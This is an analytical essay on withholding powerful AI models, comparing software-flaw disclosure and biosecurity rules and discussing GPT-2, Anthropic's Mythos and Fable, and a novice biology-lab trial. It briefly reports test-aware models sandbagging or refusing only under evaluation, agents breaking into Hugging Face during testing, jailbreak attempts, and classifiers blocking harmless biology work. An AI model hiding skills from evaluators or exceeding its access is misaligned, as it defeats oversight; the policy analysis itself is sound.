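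TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, days before the fix. Amazon does not know whether the attacker found the flaws independently or learned of them from a leak. Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports beyond the vendor because wider sharing increases the risk of leaks. PHP's maintainers had less choice about sharing, because many users get PHP from Linux distributors, which needed time to prepare their own versions.

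The patch came out on 21 October. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to consider taking offline any system they could not patch immediately. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia did so, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website with its advice on the flaws, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

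Three weeks later, attackers had made millions of attempts, but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed. Attacks were difficult partly because servers place programs at random locations in memory, and many attack tools posted online did not work. The most serious known intrusions were through Palo Alto Networks firewalls, which run PHP. In one, an attacker entered a US government-affiliated network, took a stored password and tried to break into every user's account, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*. The true number of victims may be higher, because one version of the attack could read passwords from a server's memory without leaving malicious software behind.

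Few break-ins are known, which suggests that the early leak did less damage than people feared. Full publication in August might still have been unsafe, because attackers would have had ten weeks to refine their methods before anyone could install a patch.

Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported on 19 November that more than half of some 50 million exposed servers still lacked PHP's October patch. That day PHP fixed a flaw that bypassed the patch, so people who had updated promptly had to update again, as Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* explains.

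## Where the rules of other sciences fit AI models poorly

Researchers who released early language models often defended the releases with arguments from software security. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, at first thought such models were harmless and criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2. When his own team published a similar model in full, he said that the models did carry dangers, but that this was a reason for openness because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this reasoning often works for software flaws because of facts about software that may not be true of AI.

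### What decides whether disclosure helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a disclosure helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it. The result depends mainly on who would have the knowledge anyway, who can use it, and whether a fix can reach the people at risk.

*Counterfactual possession* means getting the same knowledge even if the researcher keeps silent. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from one another, in which case publishing it adds little danger. Likewise, a warning does little good if defenders already know about the threat.

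These rules would not let researchers excuse a publication because someone else will soon publish the same thing, or because earlier papers already contain most of it. Researchers would instead have to ask what decision they want their whole field to make. This conflicts with the marginal-risk test, under which critics of a release must show that it adds to what people can already get. Both approaches are partly right. A developer gains nothing by ignoring copies that are already on thousands of computers, but if every developer also counts the releases it expects from competitors, each can use the others to justify its own release.

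Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone". Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. Ten could work out the method alone, 90 more could follow a published paper, and the other 900 could do neither. Publishing the paper adds 90 possible attackers. If the author also releases a tool that 500 of the other 900 can operate, the increase is 590.

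The table applies these questions to three kinds of finding.

| | A flaw in a program | A way to make a virus deadlier | A way to copy people's voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Often, because programs contain many flaws | Less often, because it takes a scientific discovery | Some governments could, but most criminals could not |
| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Sometimes a vaccine, though HIV still has none | Only partial ones, such as calling the person back |
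| How does the fix reach people? | Often through automatic updates | Health workers vaccinate people one by one | Everyone has to change a habit |

Software flaws do best on all three questions, so Shevlane and Dafoe think that disclosing them often improves security once the vendor has had time to write a patch. They were somewhat too optimistic about how quickly patches spread, as the slow uptake of PHP's October patch showed.

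They doubted that AI research would do as well, because they expected people to use AI mainly to imitate other people. In one early case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's useful habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch.

Software that detects AI-generated material is a possible defence, but attackers can train their models to evade it. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that could both write fake news and detect it. When they used the detector to filter out the articles it caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Detecting fake voices could require a company to monitor ordinary telephone calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases.

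The models that developers withheld in 2026 differ from the ones Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind. Mythos can be used to attack software, which can be patched, and Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to 18 months. Both facts make releasing Mythos look more like disclosing a software flaw. But a patch removes only one flaw, and an attacker can use the model to look for another. The model can also help with biology, where there may be no fix. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions can therefore have different answers for different skills of the same model.

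They also left out benefits unrelated to security, such as new medicines. Those benefits may make a release worthwhile even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

### A model can do the work itself

An AI model can carry out much of the work that a paper's readers would have to do themselves to use its method. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos-class models were skilled at several stages of a cyberattack, from scouting a target to moving through its network. In drug research, Mythos 5 chose where on a protein a drug should attach, ran the design software and recovered from failed attempts without human help.

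Biosecurity has long relied on the difficulty of making a pathogen. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that making one used to take years of training and practical skills that nobody had written down. AI agents connected to automated laboratories might let people do without both. The paper therefore treats the danger of people acquiring information separately from the danger of their acquiring a new capability. If a model can do the work needed to turn a result into a harmful use, information that once didn't count as directly usable under US biosecurity policy may now do so.

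Scanlon distinguishes between giving people reasons to act and giving them the means, and a model can do either. It gives reasons when it writes an essay in favour of a war, and means when it writes and runs the code for a computer break-in. The break-in is a clearer case of giving means than Scanlon's nerve-gas recipe, because the user does not have to understand the method. A state that banned this service would not be suppressing an argument.

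GPT-2 is harder to classify than an automated hacking service, though it was far less capable. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, which harms readers by giving them false beliefs. Under Scanlon's early principle, the state may not count that kind of harm as a reason to restrict expression. OpenAI was free to withhold its own model, but a government that banned GPT-2 because of fake news would have faced a stronger free-speech objection than one that banned an automated hacking service.

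Defenders of open release can reply that researchers study a model's weights to learn how it works and where it fails, so a ban on publishing weights restricts inquiry as well as use. In Schauer's terms, free-speech principles might then cover the weights, and the state would have to show that the harm outweighed their value. This is a good reply for published weights, but it gives little support to a company that runs a model for its customers, because the company is closer to performing a service than to publishing information.

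### Dangerous skills are hard to remove

The botulinum researchers could leave a genetic sequence out of their paper and still tell doctors what they had found. A general-purpose model has no comparable part that its developer can delete, because the developer may not have meant to teach the model a dangerous skill.

Gene therapy often uses a harmless virus to carry genes into a patient's cells. Anthropic tested how well several models could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not explicitly trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. This ability could help researchers design therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

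Anthropic offered one model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* check what people ask Fable. If a request seems to be about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers it instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it affected most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic admitted that these safeguards were too broad and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

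In early testing, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity but only 40% in biology, where a mistake could do the most damage, and Fable still refuses most biology research tasks. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, many of the earlier blocks stopped harmless work, and better classifiers can block less of it.

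These safeguards distinguish between people and between requests, rather than between skills. Anthropic notes that the same question can be useful when a security professional asks it and dangerous when a criminal does. It therefore invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An independent biologist who cannot pass the vetting loses much of the model's value, and an approved user with bad intentions still gets all of it.

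The dangerous skill stays in the model, so the safeguards work only where someone has switched them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in these safeguards that lasted about eleven months, until April 2026. Determined users may also get past the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak (a trick that works on nearly any request), but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

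The useful and dangerous parts of a paper can also be hard to separate, as with the finding that a vaccine fails against a certain strain. A developer can adjust classifiers every month and lift them for approved users, an advantage over an editor's cuts that disappears if the developer publishes the weights.

### A developer can withdraw access

Researchers can publish a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, think AI companies should consider this asymmetry when they are deeply uncertain about the consequences. Judge Warren reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article.

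Open weights, like published papers, can't be recalled once released, but controlled access is much easier to reverse. Anthropic, for example, shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored them. A developer who is unsure about a model can therefore offer it to some users, watch what they do with it, and withdraw it if necessary. The argument that publication is final gives such a developer less reason to wait than it gives a virologist.

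Tomašev and colleagues would apply this to AI systems that do sensitive research. They would also check users' identities and keep detailed records so that investigators could trace misuse to the people responsible.

Withdrawing access stops only future use, so a customer who has obtained working attack code keeps it. Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called *distillation*. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill its models, and Fable's classifiers screen for such attempts. A distilled copy might have no safeguards, and Anthropic could not switch it off.

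The developer also has to notice the misuse. Anthropic began storing records of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This somewhat reduces honest customers' privacy. Restricting access to a small group is not completely secure either. Anthropic first limited Mythos to about 50 trusted organisations, but Nature's *Too dangerous to release* mentions reports that some people had gained access without permission.

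The value of being able to revoke access to a model depends on the kind of harm. Cutting off a criminal a week into a long fraud campaign prevents most of the damage. But if someone needs only one answer to finish designing a pathogen, revoking access the next day may prevent nothing. Controlled access is therefore a weaker reason for releasing biological skills than for releasing most other skills.

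Withholding a model also cannot be fully reversed, because releasing it a year late does not help a patient who needed a drug in the meantime. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy may also shut out safety researchers who would have found a model's faults.

### Secrecy can be profitable

A scientist who withholds a discovery usually loses out, which is why Szilard wanted a fund to compensate young physicists who did so. But an AI company may be able to withhold a model from the public and still sell it to selected customers.

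When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, investors valued the company at around $380 billion and it was reportedly preparing to go public. Fortune's *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) suggested that holding back the model might pay off in the long run. The select customers with access to Mythos Preview paid more than twice what Anthropic later charged for Mythos 5, though a high price may partly reflect a model's running costs. Selective access also gives AI companies influence, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that they now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

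Companies also have commercial reasons to release models. Wasil and colleagues point out that publishing research can attract investors and talented staff. A company that limits a model to 50 organisations also gives up sales to everyone else. Anthropic may have gained from its caution, but that does not show that the caution was insincere, and a profitable restriction can still prevent harm.

The conflict of interest matters more when nobody else can check the company's claims. NSABB's members read the flu papers before they recommended redacting them. When Anthropic announced Mythos, Nature noted that researchers without access could not easily tell whether all the company's fears were justified. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, still thought the model seemed to be a "big deal". Outside testing reduces the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute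 and the evaluation group METR, among others, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

### A withheld model can keep working

A company can run a model continuously while withholding it from the public, whereas an unpublished paper has no effect unless someone reads it.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5 on many tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it but was using it "heavily". SiliconANGLE reported that staff used it to write software, generate training data for AI models and automate other engineering work. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release, so Model 2 is not a clear case of withholding because of misuse, but it does show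 how useful an unreleased model can be to its owner.

Mills reported that by November Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people in the debate wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use only. The companies could then use them to build even better models, while the defenders who might need them would have only older versions.

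Internal use can also harm outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a malfunction, not misuse, but a company that keeps a model private to protect the public has failed if the model attacks someone anyway. Employees might also misuse an internal model, and may have access to versions without the safeguards that customers face.

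Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. The spokesperson who warned Mills that internal models are not automatically safe also said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more time for security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees still worried that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

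A model that a company keeps for internal use is more like the withheld fission results, which the US government could still use, than like a redacted flu paper. A company that withholds a model because outsiders might misuse it should at least monitor how its own staff use it, and the outsiders' bad intentions don't justify whatever the company does with the model.

### The case for using biology's rules anyway

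The ethicists Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis think biology's framework for dual-use research of concern can be applied to generative AI. They would rewrite NSABB's seven categories of worrying life-science experiments to describe language models. Developers could continue research that fell into a category, but they would have to assess the risks and take precautions.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that AI systems can be compared to pathogens even though people build AI systems and pathogens exist in nature, because scientists deliberately made the airborne H5N1 viruses, which did not exist in nature. They also see a similarity in how the two fields developed. Standard biological parts made it easier for amateurs to engineer organisms, and standard tools have made it cheaper to build and adapt language models. They think nuclear physics is a worse comparison, because a bomb requires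 rare materials that governments can monitor.

Some of their proposals do not depend on the features that make models unusual. Developers would test models on standard measures of deliberate abuse, independent testers would look for unintended harms, and the developer would publish the results with the model. A company can do this whether it releases the weights, offers controlled access or keeps the model for itself. The proposals would also divide responsibility among the people who design a model, choose its training data, build products with it and use it. This is sensible for a tool that many companies adapt, and it fits the view that an attacker's choice reduces a supplier's responsibility without removing it.

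The recommendation to classify powerful generative AI research in general as dual-use research of concern seems too broad. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) created that label to pick out a small part of biology. If it covers a whole field, a review board can no longer use it to decide which projects to examine closely. A board would do better to apply it to particular capabilities, such as helping a novice grow a pathogen, and to review a model again when it gains one.

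Grinbaum and Adomaitis also acknowledge that biologists found the original guidance hard to follow, partly because it involved considering scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". They add that the benefits of a general-purpose model are difficult to estimate because its developer did not build it to solve any particular problem. A flu researcher can at least say which vaccine the work might lead to.

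Biology's rules would also be hard to enforce on AI developers, because they work mainly through public grants, while private investors and customers pay for most leading AI models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis still think the framework is worth adopting, because it would show that politicians take the technology's effects on society seriously and give them agreed terms for discussing it with developers. However, companies that do not depend on public money would follow the framework voluntarily, if at all, unless a legislature made it law.

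## How well the misuse of an AI model can be predicted

The case for withholding a model depends on predicting that somebody would misuse it. Physicists and biologists have had mixed success with such predictions. Szilard correctly predicted that publication would interest the German government, but the Californian researchers were wrong about their botulinum toxin. AI developers have a shorter record, and the best-documented early case is GPT-2.

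### What OpenAI feared in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The model could continue a few lines of text for several paragraphs, though users often needed a few tries to get a good result. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced on 14 February that the company would withhold the largest version. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, post abusive or fake content, and automate spam and phishing. The company said it was not sure the decision was right, and it knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

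OpenAI's reluctance to release GPT-2 involved two predictions, one about that model and one about its successors. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on interviews with OpenAI staff. A senior employee recalls people advising against a release before the US midterm elections of November 2018, and later being alarmed at how good the fake news about Brexit they generated had become. Staff also expected later models to be more dangerous, and wanted to set an example so that researchers would get used to withholding before then.

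In May OpenAI said it would release GPT-2 in stages. The table gives each model's size in parameters, or weights, using OpenAI's corrected figures.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about copies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Some researchers could reproduce its results. |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model as capable as this one. |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2. |
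| November | 1.5 billion | Others had released larger language models since August. |

### The students' copy

In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the original. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the two students had no experience with language models. They adapted the published code for Grover, the fake-news model, and rebuilt OpenAI's training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They argued that many people could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. According to Shevlane, their copy was generally slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second largest.

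The training took about $50,000 worth of computing, which might have deterred most students, but Google provided it free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work done on its own chips. To predict how soon others would replicate GPT-2, OpenAI would have had to foresee Google's promotion of its chips as well as other researchers' skills.

Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a model of this quality from malicious users for about four to seven months. Nobody foresaw the main benefit of the students' work either, which was their training data. Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that four years later it had become the most downloaded of 20,000 public datasets on Hugging Face.

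When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had noticed people discussing GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no working code or actual cases. It had also learned that misuse was possible, because researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell survey, readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, and the senior employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models also contributed to the decision.

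### How critics and defenders read the outcome

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, attribute disputes over withholding AI research to different beliefs about how large the risks are, whether withholding works, and what future models will require. The outcome of the GPT-2 release has different implications for each of these beliefs.

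Many critics thought the risk was small. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2019) reported that academics who worked on language mostly reacted badly, and that some considered the model nothing special and the announcement a bid for publicity. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on withholding the model, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. The lack of known misuse by November seemed to support these critics.

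Those who thought withholding would not work had stronger evidence. One professor predicted that a single person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Grover's developers, working as a team, took about two months to build a similar model, and the students' copy was public six months after OpenAI's announcement.

Defenders of withholding GPT-2 often cited the future benefits. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could make sustainable progress only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that developers mostly added safeguards and released their models until 2026, when Anthropic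 withheld Claude Mythos Preview on much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2. OpenAI's prediction about later models has therefore held up better than its prediction about GPT-2.

In *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019, argues that well-informed forecasts of AI risks eventually come true, but that "we have a poor record" of predicting when, on what scale and how severely (quoted by the developer Simon Willison in a 2024 post of the same name). Errors of timing matter for withholding because if a harm is five years away, holding a model back for nine months deprives honest users of it and protects almost nobody.

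### Why the lack of observed harm proves little

OpenAI predicted what might happen if it released the full model, but didn't release it until November. The quiet months before then are therefore a poor test of the prediction. The period after the release is a better test, but by then people who wanted such a model could also get one elsewhere.

Misuse of a text generator is also hard to detect. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output. Suppose one post in 1,000 on a social network is machine-written, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts. Among a million posts, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 machine-written ones but flag 49,950 written by people. Fewer than 2% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. OpenAI thought a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

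Even with better detection, a year without known misuse would be weak evidence that a model is harmless, as were the years without known misuse after the mousepox paper. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that a dangerous model would have a 30% chance of causing misuse that outsiders notice within a year. If nobody notices any in that year, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 50% to about 41%.

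Whether a forecast was reasonable depends on the evidence available at the time. In February 2019 OpenAI had good evidence that GPT-2 could write convincing text. It had much less evidence that propagandists were short of writers, or that any of them planned to use a model that needed several tries to produce a good paragraph. Its fears of misuse justified a warning and some research, but were a weak reason to withhold the model for long.

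### What a capability test measures

Developers now rely less on the impressions of staff who have tried a model and more on dangerous-capability tests. In these tests, they give the model tasks that an attacker would need to complete, such as working out why a virology experiment failed or turning a software flaw into a working attack. They compare its score with those of experts or earlier models.

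A high score shows that the model can do the task under test conditions, but a criminal may not get the same help from it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) points out that common biology tests measure factual knowledge and short tasks on a computer. Experts often write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer, and also has to do the physical work, such as keeping cells free of contamination. The tests also don't measure whether anyone wants to carry out an attack and can get the materials.

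Developers also tend to look for new abilities. OpenAI focused on GPT-2's writing because earlier models wrote badly. Shevlane notes that language models could also help someone monitor large amounts of text, but that GPT-2 was at most slightly better at this than existing models, so withholding it for that reason would have had no clear effect.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to both AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

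Participants attempted five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

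The AI group could use the leading models of the time, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The models included Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.5. Participants also got GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 when they came out in August.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this could also have been due to chance. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

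Before the trial, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. Both figures were much too high, but the forecasters may still have been right that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made completing the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure lay between 0.69 and 2.35. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

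The trial is useful evidence in the dispute between Kapoor and colleagues, who doubted that language models add much to the biological risk, and Nageswaran, who thinks a model can stand in for an experienced mentor. Kapoor and colleagues seem closer to the truth about beginners using the models of mid-2025. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, and developers have since released much more capable models.

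### Sudden jumps and suspicious models

A test of one model may be a poor guide to what the next can do. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 181 times. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the new model.

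Such jumps can happen even when the underlying skills improve steadily. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes the attack in about 3% of attempts (0.7¹⁰). At 95% per step, it completes about 60%. Testers can therefore get an earlier warning by measuring progress through the steps. In the laboratory trial, the AI group did no better than the internet group at finishing the core tasks, but it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

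Testing each model before release would catch many jumps in capability, but users can make a model more capable after release by connecting it to better tools. The developer can then restrict the model only if it still controls access.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested. A model that does might refuse a dangerous request that it would answer for a real criminal, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. It might also perform below its ability, which would hide a dangerous skill. It may do neither, but testers cannot rule out either from the score alone. Refusals that occur only in tests matter most for closed models, because misusers can retrain an open model until it stops refusing.

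A model that recognizes a capability test may be able to hide a skill, so low scores are less trustworthy than high ones, which require the model to complete difficult tasks. Capability tests are therefore better evidence for withholding a model than for releasing it. Trials with human participants may partly avoid this problem, because a novice's questions about an ordinary laboratory task look less like a test.

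### What a forecast should contain

A developer that withholds a model because of foreseen misuse should say who is likely to misuse it, what they would do, by when, and against what baseline the misuse would be measured. The table compares OpenAI's prediction with an invented version that people could have checked.

| | OpenAI in February 2019 | A version people could check |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "Malicious actors", some of them political | A political group with fewer than 20 staff |
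| Doing what | Producing fake news, abuse, spam and phishing | Publishing at least 10,000 fake news articles |
| By when | No date | Within a year of full release |
| Compared with what | A general claim that AI was making fake content cheaper | At least twice as many as the same staff could produce with the smallest GPT-2 |

Naming the group matters because a model that helps a beginner may add nothing to what a government can already do. The developer can use the date to decide when to reconsider. The comparison isolates the marginal risk, which researchers can test by giving similar people different tools, as Hong and colleagues did.

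The forecast also needs a probability, even a rough range, because saying that misuse "could" happen is compatible with almost any outcome. A developer can check its 20% forecasts only by making many of them and seeing whether about a fifth of the events happen.

If a developer withholds a model, nobody can check its prediction of how outsiders would have misused it. The developer should also predict things that people will be able to observe, such as when a competitor will release a similar model or how much the model will help novices in a supervised trial. The experts' forecast for the laboratory trial could be checked in this way, and it was about five times too high for the group with AI.

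## Whom withholding a model delays

Withholding a model delays both people who would misuse it and people who would use it to protect themselves. The best evidence on who waits longer comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 and gave to selected defenders.

### What Anthropic decided

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. They found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

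Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. It expected other developers to have similar models soon and thought some might not release them safely, so it wanted defenders to fix as much software as possible before then.

Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its hacking skills. In its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company judged that the risk of a catastrophe from new biological weapons would remain low even after a general release, though it was quite uncertain about this. It also said its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

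Project Glasswing gave access to the model, for defensive security work only, to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. This was a *defender-first window*, a period in which only chosen defenders may use a capability before its wider release.

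### The release nine weeks later

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, to join Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic also said that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

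A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. Existing Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the less restricted version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, said the company had become more confident in its safeguards. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release.

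Anthropic's two statements are hard to reconcile, but the company may have relaxed its requirement that safeguards be precise. On 2 June it wanted strong and precise safeguards, but it later released Fable knowing that the model's safeguards were too broad. Although the share sale gave Anthropic a motive to hurry, it does not show that the company released the model too early.

The release ended the wait for most programmers and office workers, but not for many security researchers, because Fable would often route their requests to a weaker model. In October Anthropic expanded a programme through which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

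### How soon others caught up

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, whereas students had taken six months to copy GPT-2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GPT-5.5's hacking ability similar to Mythos Preview's, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both models could complete a simulated attack on a company network that had no active defences.

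Mythos Preview was clearly ahead in other tests. Thomas Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. In another test, Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of 898 real flaws, and GPT-5.5 for 120.

| Released in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | 57.2 on ExploitBench |
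| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | The public, with limits on risky uses | 40.7 on ExploitBench |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai | Anyone, as open weights | 21.4 on ExploitBench |
| 22 June | Updated GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted security professionals | 85.6% on CyberGym, a different test |

Eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) described the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber as a rival to Mythos.

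The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions a similar argument, that GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of tests but caused no such alarm at its launch. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called Mythos a step up from earlier models, and the ExploitBench scores suggest that it kept a lead in writing attacks. The critics have better reason to doubt that the lead was large across all hacking skills, or that it lasted long.

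GPT-5.5's public version restricted dangerous requests, so someone planning an attack could not fully substitute it for Mythos Preview. Open weights would remove that obstacle. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, which suggests that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This is an extrapolation from other models, and GLM-5.2's low score in June shows that open-weight models still had far to go in writing attacks.

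### Who finds a substitute first

Daniel Commey (2026) built a mathematical model of this problem in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* It includes *sophisticated adversaries* and *distributed defenders*. Sophisticated adversaries, such as governments and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute if a developer withholds its AI model. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the AI model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Distributed defenders, such as the many people who maintain software, often lack those options.

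Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at their own constant average rate, so the average wait is 1 divided by the rate. In his main example, the rate is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. He chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

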